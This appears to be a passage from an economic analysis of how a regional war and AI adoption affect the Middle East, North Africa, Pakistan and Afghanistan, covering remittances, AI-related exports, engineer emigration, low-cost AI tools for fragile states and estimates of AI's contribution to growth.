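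The supply of gas may be a problem as well as its price. Pakistan normally buys most of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, whose production has collapsed. Pakistani homes and businesses have installed so many solar panels since 2023 that the country now needs less gas, which should reduce the effect. Egypt and Jordan depend on pipeline gas from Israel, which shut its largest field for nearly two weeks during its June 2025 war with Iran.

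Remittances, the money that migrants send home, are even larger than Pakistan's fuel bill, at about $38 billion in the same fiscal year. A little over half came from the GCC states. A 10% fall in remittances from the GCC would cost Pakistan about $2 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. Remittances can rise just before they fall, because a hotel worker who loses a job in Dubai may bring home several years of savings. Strong figures for 2026 would therefore offer only limited reassurance about 2027.

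Governments can hold down fuel prices, which costs them money, or let prices rise, which adds to inflation. Egypt can hardly afford the first option, since interest payments took up about half of the spending in its 2025–26 budget. War also makes lenders and insurers charge more for risk, so debt becomes more expensive to refinance. Money that Egypt spends on extra interest or fuel can't go to schools or internet networks, so the war could slow the spread of AI even in countries that no missile has hit.

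The World Bank offered $25 billion in crisis funds at the start of the war, but few governments had asked for the money. By October, it was discussing aid with 30 to 40 countries, which suggests the pressure was growing. The Bank warned that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that alters weather elsewhere, could disrupt Pakistan's monsoon and add to food shortages.

### AI-related exports from Morocco and Tunisia

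Morocco and Tunisia have become the region's main exporters of AI-related goods, according to the World Bank. La Presse de Tunisie's accounts of the finding do not name the goods or give their value. According to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the World Trade Organization uses a similar category that includes semiconductors and servers.

Neither Morocco nor Tunisia makes advanced AI chips or is known for building servers, so most of their AI-related exports are probably components and simpler equipment. STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, has a large plant at Bouskoura, near Casablanca, where workers package and test chips made elsewhere. In Tunisia, the French company Sagemcom makes internet routers and electricity meters. Many of these products end up in cars and homes. Trade categories are usually based on what a product is, so a chip can count as AI-related even if it ends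 up in an electric car.

The ranking is a little surprising, because traders in Dubai re-export large quantities of phones, computers and chips. The Bank may have left out re-exports or measured these goods as a share of each country's total exports. Either method could rank a small manufacturing country above the Emirates.

Morocco's electrical and electronics industry exported goods worth about 18 billion dirhams (roughly $1.8 billion) in 2024, or about 4% of the country's goods exports, according to official trade figures. This is an upper limit for AI-related exports, since only part of the total would count. The contribution to GDP is smaller still, because factories import many of the parts.

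The number of jobs is probably modest too. Packaging chips requires expensive machines and trained technicians. The Bouskoura plant employs a few thousand people, while Morocco's car industry, including the factories that assemble wiring by hand, employs more than 200,000. But electronics jobs tend to need more skill and give engineers a reason to stay.

AI-related products accounted for 47% of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2026, according to the WTO. Because this is a share of growth, not of all trade, it could fall quickly if companies build fewer data centres. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, expects growth in goods trade to slow from 4.7% in 2025 to between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2026, partly because the AI boom is likely to cool. It warns that relying on one group of products leaves trade more vulnerable to shocks.

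Morocco is trying to secure a place in the industry. It has joined a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind advanced AI, according to Faouzi (2026), in *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry*. Membership might attract American investors, but it could become awkward because Morocco has courted Chinese manufacturers, including the battery maker Gotion. The World Bank considers the region's high-tech exports and digital investment too small to offset the immediate costs of the war, and sees them mainly as a sign that long-term growth need not depend on oil and gas.

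### Engineers who leave

The region is producing more engineers, but they are moving to OECD countries (mostly rich economies in Europe, North America and East Asia) and to Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to EconoTimes. Its account of the Bank's findings gives no numbers. National figures are patchy but suggest that the loss is much heavier in some countries than in others.

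Tunisia's professional body for engineers estimated in 2023 that about 39,000 of its roughly 90,000 members had left the country. The estimate covers departures over many years, and the body campaigns for better pay, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Even half that number would be a serious loss for a country of 12 million people.

In Pakistan, the government office that registers workers going abroad counted about 11,000 engineers in 2024 and 2025 combined, or less than 2% a year of the more than 300,000 engineers on the national register. The count leaves out people who leave as students and stay abroad, and many programmers never register as engineers, so the loss of computing workers is probably larger.

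Pakistan's $38 billion in remittances is weak evidence that money sent home makes up for the loss of engineers, because engineers were less than 1% of the about 1.5 million workers who registered to leave in those two years. Most of the others were labourers, drivers and tradespeople. Engineers earn more, but they are also more likely to take their families with them, so they have less reason to send money home.

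Suppose an engineer earns $10,000 a year in Lahore and moves to Riyadh for $40,000. If the engineer sends a quarter of the new salary home, Pakistan receives as much as the old salary. But it still loses the engineer's taxes, work and mentoring of junior colleagues. If the engineer instead works remotely from Lahore for $20,000, nearly all the money stays in Pakistan, but a local hospital or bank that wants to introduce AI still has to compete with the foreign employer's pay.

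Emigration can also increase the supply of skills. The economists Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales studied how American demand for programmers affected India in the 1990s and 2000s. They found that the chance of a job in the United States led many more Indians to study computing than were able to leave. Those who stayed, and some who came back, helped India's software industry grow.

Pakistan and Egypt have large enough populations to repeat some of this if their universities can teach more students well and domestic firms want to hire them. Tunisia's prospects are weaker because it has already lost a large share of its engineers, and its small home market gives them fewer reasons to return. Remote work is probably a better hope for Tunisia than return migration.

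### Pakistan's programmers and freelancers

Pakistan is the clearest example in this group of how AI could both help and hurt a country. Its exports of computing and telecommunications services reached about $3.8 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2025, 18% more than the year before. They are still less than 1% of GDP and about a tenth of what migrants send home. The industry ranges from software companies with hundreds of staff to students who design logos on their phones.

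Pakistan has more than two million freelancers by official estimates, but their recorded export earnings that year were below $1 billion, an average of less than $500 each. Most are probably inactive or part-time, and some income arrives through channels that the central bank does not count. PayPal, which many foreign clients use, does not offer its normal service in the country, so freelancers must use other payment companies.

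The table is a rough guide to what AI agents could take over.

| Work sold abroad | Tasks AI can do largely alone | Tasks that still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing and testing standard code, fixing common faults | Working out what a client needs, taking responsibility for failures |
| Graphic design | Simple logos, product pictures, versions of an advertisement | Developing a brand with a client |
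| Customer support | Routine questions by chat or email | Disputes and unusual cases |
| Data entry and translation | Most ordinary documents | Checking legal or medical documents |

AI has improved fastest at these kinds of work, and one large freelance platform has reported a sharp fall in outsourcing to developing countries. Pakistan's exports kept growing for years after ChatGPT appeared, so AI has not yet caused a general collapse in demand. But total exports could keep rising while beginners find less work, because established firms can use AI to take on more projects without hiring.

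How much freelancers gain from AI will depend partly on how they charge. If AI halves the time a job takes, programmers who bill by the hour earn half as much unless they find more work. Those who charge a fixed price keep the full fee and have time for a second project, at least until competitors cut their prices. Freelancers who deal directly with clients and can sell a finished result are best placed to benefit. AI also helps Pakistanis write to those clients in fluent English, though it does the same for their rivals elsewhere.

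The wider labour market is less exposed. Pakistan's labour force survey for 2024–25 found about 77 million people in work, a third of them in farming, and an unemployment rate of about 7%. If the World Bank's averages for developing countries applied, AI could automate about 3.5 million of those jobs and assist with another 12.5 million. The survey predates the war and was too early to show much effect from the AI agents of 2026.

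In developing economies in general, the harm from generative AI could come before the benefits, according to a joint paper from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, covered in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. The paper attributes this to weaker digital infrastructure and differences in how people organise their work. In Pakistan, freelancers and call-centre staff already work online, where a foreign client can replace them with software at once. Many of the teachers and shopkeepers whom AI could assist lack a good connection, a suitable device or the money for a subscription. A standard AI subscription costs $20 a month, about a seventh of the average Pakistani wage in the survey. Free tools narrow this gap, but the most capable agents usually cost more than $20.

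Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025. It aims to train a million people in AI by 2030 and to set up public funds for research and new companies. The government has also set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI data centres, which would use some of the country's spare generating capacity.

The training target is very ambitious, and short courses in routine coding would prepare people for work that AI is taking over. Training accountants, nurses and civil servants to use AI in their existing jobs would probably do more good. Exporters also need reliable internet. In September 2025, damage to undersea cables near Jeddah slowed the internet across Pakistan, and a freelancer who misses a deadline because of a slow connection may lose the client.

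Egypt is also relying on outsourcing, but more on call centres and other business services. In November 2025, its government signed agreements with 55 companies that promised 75,000 new jobs over three years. Its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims for 30,000 specialists, a more realistic target than Pakistan's one million. Egypt sells support in Arabic, English and several European languages, and AI can now hold routine conversations in most of them. The agreements may still produce jobs, but Egypt would be safer seeking engineering and software design contracts than expanding its call centres.

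## Afghanistan, Yemen and other economies in conflict: low-cost AI tools

AI could help ease shortages of skilled workers and improve public services in the region's fragile and conflict-affected economies, according to La Presse de Tunisie's account of the World Bank's findings. The Bank adds that intermittent electricity, limited internet access and weak institutions are obstacles. It therefore puts most emphasis on small AI, meaning cheap, single-task tools designed for such conditions.

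### Hunger, return and displacement

More than 4 million people had to return to Afghanistan from neighbouring countries in 2025 and 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is about 8% of the country's population, and the Bank expects output per person to fall. This can happen even while the economy grows. If output rises by 4% in a year when the population rises by 8%, output per person falls by nearly 4%.

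The United Nations projects that 19.2 million Afghans will face acute food insecurity this winter, including 5 million at emergency level, one step below famine (Arab News, *UN says 19 mn Afghans facing acute food insecurity by April*, 2026). More than 4 million children under six will need treatment for acute malnutrition in 2027, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The Bank gave figures for three other economies at an event it published on 5 November:

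- In Gaza, 50% of households were both displaced and short of food. The share facing at least one of these problems is probably higher.
- In Yemen, one child in four suffered acute malnutrition in the areas that aid workers could reach. The figure leaves out the areas they could not reach, where conditions may be worse.
- In Lebanon, the number of displaced people had fallen to 350,000, from 1.2 million at the start of the conflict.

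Lebanon is a middle-income country with many graduates, so its needs differ from Afghanistan's. The World Bank's label of "fragile" describes the effects of conflict and weak government in these countries more than their people's skills.

### What power and internet access allow

The figures below are approximate and mostly date from 2023 to 2025.

| Economy | Electricity | Internet |
|---|---|---|
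| Afghanistan | About 85% of people have some supply, often from a small solar panel | About three people in ten are online |
| Yemen | About three-quarters have some supply, many from household solar panels | Fewer than one person in five is online |
| Gaza | Israel cut off grid power in October 2023, leaving residents with solar panels and generators | Before that war, Israel limited mobile networks to 2G, which carries calls, texts and very slow data |

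Access can also disappear overnight. The Taliban shut down the internet across Afghanistan for about two days in the autumn of 2025.

These conditions rule out running large models locally, because a server with several AI chips can draw kilowatts day and night. Video consultations and AI agents that work inside online software would fail too often to be useful. Phones are more practical, because a phone battery holds only around 15 watt-hours, which a 10-watt solar panel can supply in about two hours of strong sun. Calls and texts work on 2G, and a program stored on the phone needs no signal.

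### How the tools run on a phone

Where a model can run depends largely on its number of parameters, the internal values that store what it has learned. The World Bank's World Development Report gives these typical sizes.

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where the model can run | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 gigabytes | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 gigabytes | A single server | Local network |
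| More than 100 billion | More than 200 gigabytes | Data centre | Constant internet |

Even a 2-gigabyte language model is too large for many cheap phones, but a model that only recognises crop diseases can be about a hundred times smaller. At a 2G speed of 100 kilobits a second, a 20-megabyte app takes about 27 minutes to download. The language model takes 44 hours, so an aid agency would do better to hand it out on memory cards.

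The World Bank's farming example works roughly as follows. A farmer photographs a leaf, and the model compares the image with patterns it learned from thousands of labelled photographs. It calculates a probability for each disease it was trained to recognise, and the app displays stored advice for the most likely one. All of this happens on the phone, so the farmer needs a connection only to install or update the app, or to ask a human expert about an unclear case.

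The Bank's other example is a nurse who gets help with clinical decisions on a basic smartphone. In the simplest version, the nurse enters the patient's age, temperature and symptoms, and the tool applies rules from medical guidelines. It takes up little space and always gives the same answer to the same inputs. A language model can handle questions that the designers did not foresee, but it needs a better phone or a connection. According to the World Bank, the size of the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from 540 billion parameters in 2022 to 3.8 billion in 2024. Compressed, the 2024 model would need about 2 gigabytes.

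Older keypad phones can't run AI, but their owners can call or text a model that runs elsewhere. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary voice call. Speech is particularly useful in Afghanistan, where fewer than four in ten adults could read in 2021.

Local languages cause fewer problems for a crop app than for a chatbot. A crop app has a fixed set of messages, which a few speakers of Dari or Pashto could record in a day or two, while a chatbot has to handle whatever the user says. In one test the World Bank cites, a leading model's accuracy in Arabic fell from 94% to about 65% when researchers replaced one formal word with an Egyptian one. Yemeni dialects could cause similar errors.

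Many tools that people call small AI still need the internet. Digital Watch's *World Bank highlights ‘Small AI’ for farmers and rural communities* reports that one of the World Bank president's examples is a health worker in Indonesia who uses a basic connection to reach a diagnostic system. About three years after the crop app PlantVillage+ reached her area, a Kenyan farmer who uses it told China Daily (2026) that she would like an offline version and local languages. Rethink Priorities' *AI for health* reviewed organisations that use AI for health and found that just under half appeared to rely on frontier models, the most advanced available, which normally run in data centres.

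### What field evaluations have measured

Few researchers have tested whether these tools improve people's lives. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The table lists some of the better evaluations (Korom et al., 2025; Vatsa et al., 2025; Henkel et al., 2024; Tan et al., 2024; Mrisho et al., 2020).

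| Tool | Design | Result | How it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians with and without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Large model in the cloud |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Trial across 40 health facilities | Pregnant women and new mothers knew more and sought care more often | Text messages to a server |
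| Rori, Ghana | Trial with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools | Gains in mathematics equal to about an extra year of learning | WhatsApp messages to a large model |
| ePOCT+, Tanzania | Randomised trial in 40 health facilities | Staff prescribed antibiotics to 23% of sick children instead of 70%, with no more treatment failures | Fixed medical rules on a tablet |
| Nuru, East Africa | Comparison with people who identified cassava diseases | 65% accuracy, against 40–58% for agricultural advisers | Small model on a phone, offline |

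None of these studies took place in one of the region's fragile economies. They also offer little direct evidence that an AI model can help a nurse who has no internet connection. The AI Consult study was large, but the tool used a cloud model in Nairobi clinics with electronic records. ePOCT+ is better suited to rural Afghanistan, but it applies rules that doctors wrote and does not learn from data. The Tanzanian clinics that used it also received extra diagnostic tests and mentoring, which probably contributed to the result.

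Korom and colleagues measured errors in medical records and found no clear difference in how many patients later said they felt better. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study. In the PROMPTS trial, women received reminders and could reach human staff as well as automated answers, so the results cannot be attributed to the AI model alone.

Rori's result is striking for a running cost of about $5 per pupil. But one of the Bank's specialists says in the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) that pupils used it for an hour a day over eight months, whereas Henkel and colleagues gave them two half-hour sessions a week. The shorter time makes the gains more impressive, but with only 11 schools, a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. A school in Gaza would also have trouble keeping up regular sessions for eight months.

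Most of the other evidence consists of lists of projects. The World Bank's online repository has more than 100 examples of AI use from over 65 countries, and its *Harnessing AI for Agricultural Transformation* draws on 60 case studies. These collections can give a ministry ideas, but they contain little information on how often the tools fail. Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* reports 15,000 downloads of the crop-disease app Tumaini by people in India, Latin America and several African countries, but download counts also don't show how many users saved a crop.

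A $60 million programme to evaluate AI for health in low- and middle-income countries should provide better evidence. Three foundations launched the three-year programme in February 2026, according to The Borgen Project. It will give priority to tools designed for places with few resources.

### Whether AI can ease staff shortages

Nuru is the best evidence that a phone can provide some missing expertise. It outperformed trained advisers, and its accuracy rose to 74–88% when users checked six leaves per plant. But its developers trained it on cassava, which Afghan farmers do not grow. A version for Afghan wheat or grapes would need new field tests and photographs, and few experts are available to label them.

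Better crop diagnosis would also do little about the main causes of hunger this winter. Nearly 40% of Afghans face acute food insecurity despite a strong farming season, according to Inter Press Service's *Food Insecurity and Child Malnutrition Worsen in Afghanistan Despite Strong Agricultural Season* (2026). Many families evidently cannot afford the food that farmers produce. An app might protect one household's income, but it cannot replace lost wages or food aid.

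In health care, AI can reduce some kinds of work while adding to others. Cough Against TB, an Indian app that analyzes cough sounds for signs of tuberculosis, flags nine in ten people who have the disease. Suppose health workers use it to screen 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. It would flag 18 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy people, another 196 would need a laboratory test. That makes 214 tests instead of 1,000, but a district without a laboratory would gain little from the screening.

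A tool can also create extra work for its users when conditions differ from those its developers expected. Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took in Thai clinics, because the lighting was unsuitable. The nurses used written medical histories instead to decide which of these patients to send home. Clinics in Yemen with unreliable power could easily have the same problem.

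Software cannot address the causes of some health care shortages. In December 2024, the Taliban barred women from training as nurses and midwives, although many Afghan women can see only female health workers. Decision support might help the remaining midwives handle more difficult cases, but it will not replace those who can no longer qualify. More than 400 Afghan health facilities closed or suspended services in 2025 after foreign aid fell. AI is therefore more likely to help existing staff work better than to make up for missing staff.

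### Errors, upkeep and personal data

An inexperienced nurse working alone is most likely to benefit from medical advice but least able to notice when it is wrong. The risk is greater when patients differ from those in the tool's training data. For instance, severely malnourished children can have a serious infection without a fever, so a tool that relies heavily on temperature could miss it. This could affect many children in Yemen. The World Bank accepts that smaller models fail more often in unfamiliar conditions, and it wants tools that screen patients to meet a much higher standard than tools for everyday tasks.

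Working offline also makes errors harder to find. Developers cannot see a wrong diagnosis that never leaves the phone, and a nurse may keep using old treatment advice for months after the guidelines change. It would make sense for staff to bring their phones to a district office every month to update the software and have a doctor review a sample of cases. This would require a doctor, transport and funding for both.

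If a charity's own server costs $30,000 a year to maintain and a commercial service charges one cent per question, the server is cheaper only above 3 million questions a year. Few projects in Yemen would reach that number, so most would use the commercial service and depend on a foreign company and an internet connection.

The World Bank sees an advantage in models that organisations run on their own hardware, because the data can stay in the country. But under the Taliban or in Houthi-held Yemen, the authorities may find it easier to seize data kept in the country. A clinic's records could identify a woman who sought contraception or a man with a gunshot wound. The safest tool would keep no names and delete each case after use, though this would make it harder to check for errors. The World Bank warns that if AI erodes privacy or builds bias into government decisions, trust will be hard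 to recover.

### Small AI and basic investment

Aid cuts make cheap tools more attractive but harder to support. In January, before the regional war, the World Bank (2026) reported that lower foreign assistance had strained Yemen's health system and raised the risk of famine and disease. The Bank's October 2026 *Food Security Update* cites a World Food Programme warning that escalating conflict in Yemen is cutting off life-saving help.

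Most new money for AI is going to safer places. A $50 million project by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI will bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 per clinic, so even a cheap app can need an expensive programme around it. Donors have good reason to start in a stable country, but their results will be only a rough guide to how such tools would perform in Afghanistan or Gaza.

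The World Bank responds to such concerns by arguing that small AI adds to basic investment and helps people in the meantime. This is reasonable for a country that is building power lines and training nurses, but less convincing where war is destroying infrastructure or donors are withdrawing, because the wait for basic services could last decades. In those places, donors would do best to begin with equipment that is useful even if the AI fails. For example, a solar panel on a clinic roof can power lights and a vaccine refrigerator as well as charge a nurse's phone.

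## How much AI could add to growth, and what limits it

The World Bank does not appear to have estimated how much AI could add to the region's growth. Its headline AI figures for the region are shares of jobs, and it explains the 2027 rebound without referring to AI. The closest substitute is the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), a review of existing estimates that accompanied its June forecasts. Those estimates range from 0.07 to about one percentage point a year, and most are for the United States and other rich economies.

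### Why the global estimates differ

The estimates concern total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, would leave output 0.7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimate a gain of one percentage point a year, which would leave output about 10% higher over the same period.

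In Acemoglu's calculation, AI could do or assist with about 20% of work in the US economy, and he expects firms to find it worth using for about 23% of that work within ten years. Experiments suggested that AI cuts labour costs in such tasks by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 15%. Multiplying 20%, 23% and 15% gives 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

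Briggs and Kodnani assume that AI keeps improving, that firms adopt it widely and that many kinds of workers benefit. According to the World Bank, estimates of the share of US tasks that AI will make more productive range from 5% to 15%. If the lowest growth estimate goes with 5% and the highest with 15%, the share of tasks accounts for a factor of three in the fourteenfold difference between the two growth estimates. The remaining factor of nearly five would have to come from larger gains in each task or from effects that Acemoglu leaves out.

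Economists also disagree about whether the gain will last. Most US studies assume a one-time rise in productivity spread over about ten years, after which growth returns to its old rate. If AI also speeds up scientific research, growth could stay higher for much longer.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, because they rely on experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and today's systems can do far more office work. His adoption rate may hold up better, because it depends on how quickly firms change. By one count in the June review, fewer than one in five US firms use AI. The Bank's later figure of 43% probably reflects a broader definition of use and a different sample of firms, as well as some real growth in adoption.

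The World Bank used the published estimates to build three scenarios, starting from a baseline in which global productivity grows by 0.8% a year.

| Estimate or scenario | Addition to annual growth | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| World Bank, middle of the published estimates | 0.6 points | 6% |
| World Bank, optimistic | 1.0 point | 10% |
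| World Bank, transformative | 1.9 points | 21% |

The transformative scenario assumes that the whole world matches the fastest productivity growth that economies have achieved over ten years. For comparison, the review estimates that electricity contributed about 0.9 points a year in Europe, and computers and communications technology about 0.5. Electricity took decades to have this effect because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

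All three scenarios use the same productivity gain for rich and developing economies, which the World Bank calls especially optimistic for developing ones. The few studies that cover developing economies generally find much smaller gains there.

### A rough calculation for the region

The same approach gives a rough figure for the region:

gain in output per worker ≈ share of work affected × adoption in that work × average productivity gain

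Suppose that AI could assist with 16% of work, that people use it in 25% of that work, and that it makes them 15% more productive on average. Multiplying the three gives a total gain of 0.6%. If that gain took ten years to arrive, it would add only 0.06 percentage points a year to growth.

The 16% is roughly the World Bank's estimate for developing economies. The 15% comes from a study of customer-support agents in the Philippines by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The agents had an AI assistant that suggested replies, and the least experienced gained most. The assistant was much weaker than current models, but customer support suits AI unusually well, so 15% could be too low or too high for other jobs. The 25% is an assumption.

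A gain of 0.6% would add about $26 billion a year to the region's output of roughly $4.4 trillion. The war's combined cost in 2026 and 2027 is about 8% of a year's output, which would take about 13 years of this gain to recover.

| Adoption in the affected work | Total gain if AI raises productivity by 15% | Total gain if AI raises productivity by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
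| 50% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Uncertainty about adoption affects the estimate more than uncertainty about exposure does. Raising the share of jobs exposed to AI from 13% to 20%, the Bank's range for the region, increases the estimated gain from 0.5% to 0.75%, while raising adoption from 10% to 50% increases it fivefold.

Better AI could change all three inputs. If AI could assist with 30% of work, people used it for half of that work, and it made them 30% more productive, the total gain would be 4.5%, or about 0.4 points a year over a decade. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 points a year seems reasonable for the region, with the Gulf states near the top. The region grew by about 4% in 2025, so even an extra 0.4 points would be a useful but modest addition.

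### What the formula omits

The formula treats every job as equally productive, but a bank employee or software developer usually produces more than a farmer and can get more help from AI. If the affected 16% of jobs produced 25% of the region's output, the gain in the example would be 0.9% instead of 0.6%.

It also covers only jobs that AI assists. Suppose AI could automate another 5% of jobs and employers automated a quarter of those. About 1.25% of workers would be free to do something else. If they all found equally productive work, the region's output would rise by about 1.25%, twice the gain from assistance. If none of them found work, output would stay the same and unemployment would rise. The gain from automation therefore depends on whether the region can create jobs, which it has long struggled to do.

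New tasks and industries could add more than either. If 1% of the region's workers moved to new AI-related businesses and produced twice as much as before, GDP would rise by about another 1%, taking the total in the original example to 1.6%. If the new businesses instead hired people from outside the labour force, such as some of the region's many women without jobs, GDP would rise by about 2%. No one can predict with much confidence how large these industries will become, which is a major reason long-run forecasts differ so much.

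Other effects reduce AI's contribution to growth. As AI makes office work cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on things it cannot easily provide, such as construction and personal care. Overall growth then depends more on productivity in those activities, an effect economists call Baumol's growth disease. This also limits the total gain. Even if AI did all the work of an industry that employs 10% of workers, and those workers all found equally productive jobs elsewhere, total output would rise by only about 11%.

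### Larger claims

Consultancies have published much higher figures. PwC estimated in 2018 that AI would add $320 billion to the economies of the Gulf states and Egypt in 2030, or about 11% of their GDP. The World Economic Forum and Bain estimated that AI could be worth $1 trillion to the Middle East and North Africa by 2030, as MEED reported in October.

The second figure, $1 trillion, could be an annual amount or a running total. The Middle East and North Africa, without Pakistan and Afghanistan, produced about $4 trillion a year before the war. An extra $1 trillion a year by 2030 would be a quarter of that, and to reach it in four years, AI would have to add about 5.7 percentage points to growth each year. If $1 trillion is the total for 2027 to 2030 and the benefit rises steadily, AI would have to add about 2.5 points a year. Both rates are higher than in the World Bank's transformative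 scenario. The estimate may include benefits that are not part of GDP, but it is hard to believe as a growth forecast, especially since the same study found a wide gap between ambition and adoption.

In 2022 the World Bank calculated that full digitalisation could raise GDP per person in the Middle East and North Africa by at least 46% over 30 years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Economic Digitalization in Middle East Can Generate $1.6 Trillion in Gains*. That estimate was for digital technology in general rather than AI specifically.

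| Source | Claim | Addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrative example | 0.6% over ten years | 0.06 points |
| PwC, 2018 | 11% of GDP by 2030 | About 0.9 points |
| World Bank, 2022, all digital technology | 46% over 30 years | About 1.3 points |
| World Economic Forum and Bain, 2026 | $1 trillion by 2030 | 2.5 to 5.7 points |

The digitalisation figure assumes that the whole economy adopts the technology, but more than four years later many of the region's firms still use little of it. Estimates of AI's potential usually rest on a similar assumption, so the same caution applies to them.

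### Too little Arabic

The first limit is Arabic's small presence online. Arabic speakers are about 6% of the world's people, but Arabic accounts for only 0.7% of web addresses, the World Bank's chief economist for the region said, according to EconoTimes.

The second number probably comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and sorts them by main language, or from a similar count. Arabic has recently made up about 0.6% to 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages, and English more than 40%. Many developers train their AI models on this archive. The count understates how much Arabic people produce, because it misses most conversations in messaging apps and speech in videos.

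Persian and Urdu are also badly under-represented in training data, according to La Presse de Tunisie. This affects Iran, Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together have nearly half of the region's people.

Missing data about local conditions can cause problems even when a model handles the language well. JobMatch.ps, a job-matching service in Gaza and the West Bank, had little success at first because its developers had trained it on data from European labour markets. A system trained on German vacancies may give a lot of weight to formal qualifications and previous employers. That would do little for a Palestinian builder who found every earlier job through relatives.

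In the formula, weak language support lowers both adoption and the gain from each use. A clerk who saves an hour a day with AI but spends half an hour correcting its Arabic gains half as much, and may stop using it. The effect should be smaller for a bank in Dubai or a software company in Lahore, where staff often work in English, and for Tunisian firms that work in French. It is probably largest in shops, clinics and government offices, where people speak dialect.

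### Less use at work than incomes predict

People in richer countries generally use AI more. But even the region's wealthy economies use it less than their incomes would predict, according to EconoTimes' account of the chief economist's remarks. The main exception is the United Arab Emirates, where people in a wide range of occupations use AI.

The public data support the point about the Emirates but do not measure use at work directly. Ata writes that the World Bank ranks the Emirates among the top ten countries for ChatGPT use.

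According to Microsoft's estimates, which cover several AI services, about 64% of working-age people in the Emirates used AI at the end of 2025, the highest share in the world, compared with 28% in the United States. These figures include students and people who use AI only at home, so the share who use it at work must be lower.

Oil probably explains part of the shortfall in AI use in the other Gulf states. It raises average income without creating many office jobs, so predictions of AI use based on income alone are too high. But the Emirates also has oil wealth, so other Gulf governments and employers could probably do more. Dubai's many international companies may explain some of the difference between the Emirates and its neighbors.

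Firms that have adopted AI often use it only for simple tasks. In Jordan, 96% of adopting firms use it to produce text, images, audio or video, but fewer than 5% have built it into their production processes or decision-making systems, according to La Presse de Tunisie. A simple count of adopters can therefore be misleading, because it includes firms such as a furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements. Such use still saves time, so it would be too pessimistic to count only firms with deeper use. Doing so would cut effective adoption in the example from 25% to about 1%, and the gain would almost disappear.

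Deeper use of AI requires investment, and the region's firms invest little. 24% have invested in physical capital, compared with 37% in other emerging and developing economies. Few firms formally train workers or introduce new products.

The costs of reorganising a business also come before the benefits. In June, the World Bank's *Making AI work* estimated that more than 3 billion people use generative AI each month and asked why global productivity had not yet risen. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity can fall before it rises because firms first spend money and staff time on new software, training and data. A company with little cash or expensive credit may not be able to get through the initial fall, and the war has made both problems more common.

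### Whether AI will widen the gaps between countries

The Economic Research Forum's *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA* argues that the region should worry more about countries' unequal ability to use AI than about how many jobs it replaces. Countries with money, computing power and skills could raise productivity and attract new industries. Workers elsewhere could keep their jobs but remain in low-productivity work, an outcome the article calls technological marginalisation.

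According to the article, exposure to AI does not by itself determine what happens to wages. Wages also depend on whether employers have the data, finance and managers to use AI, and on whether a country builds new businesses around it or only imports other countries' systems. A bank in Cairo and a small retailer on the same street could have very different results, so there would be a divide within countries as well as between them. Tunisia and Jordan have many graduates with digital skills, so the article does not simply contrast the Gulf with everyone else.

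The main numerical evidence comes from a 2025 IMF study by Cerutti and colleagues, which estimated that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation would narrow the gap but might not close it. These results come from a model and depend on how the researchers measured readiness, but they agree with the other studies the World Bank reviewed.

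The formula suggests that differences in AI use alone would widen income gaps between countries only slightly. Suppose AI can assist with 19% of work in the Emirates and 16% in Egypt, and people use it in 60% of that work in the Emirates and 15% in Egypt. With the same 15% productivity gain, output per worker would rise by 1.7% in the Emirates and 0.4% in Egypt. This would raise GDP per person in the Emirates from about 15 times Egypt's to about 15.2 times.

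A large divergence would need something more, such as new industries based mostly in the Gulf that attract engineers from the rest of the region. This is the more worrying part of the forum's argument, and engineers are already leaving the middle-income countries. The gap could also widen for reasons that have little to do with AI, or narrow for a time, as it has in 2026 while the oil importers grew and the Gulf contracted.

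In several occupations, however, AI has helped less experienced workers most, so a cheap tool could be worth more in a country where expertise is scarce. Poorer countries can also use models that others have paid to develop. But both advantages depend on people having an internet connection and a reason to use the tools, and many young people in the region have no job in which to use them. In 2023, 31.5% of young people in the Middle East and North Africa were not in work, education or training. Among young women, the share was 44.2%.

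### What the World Bank recommends

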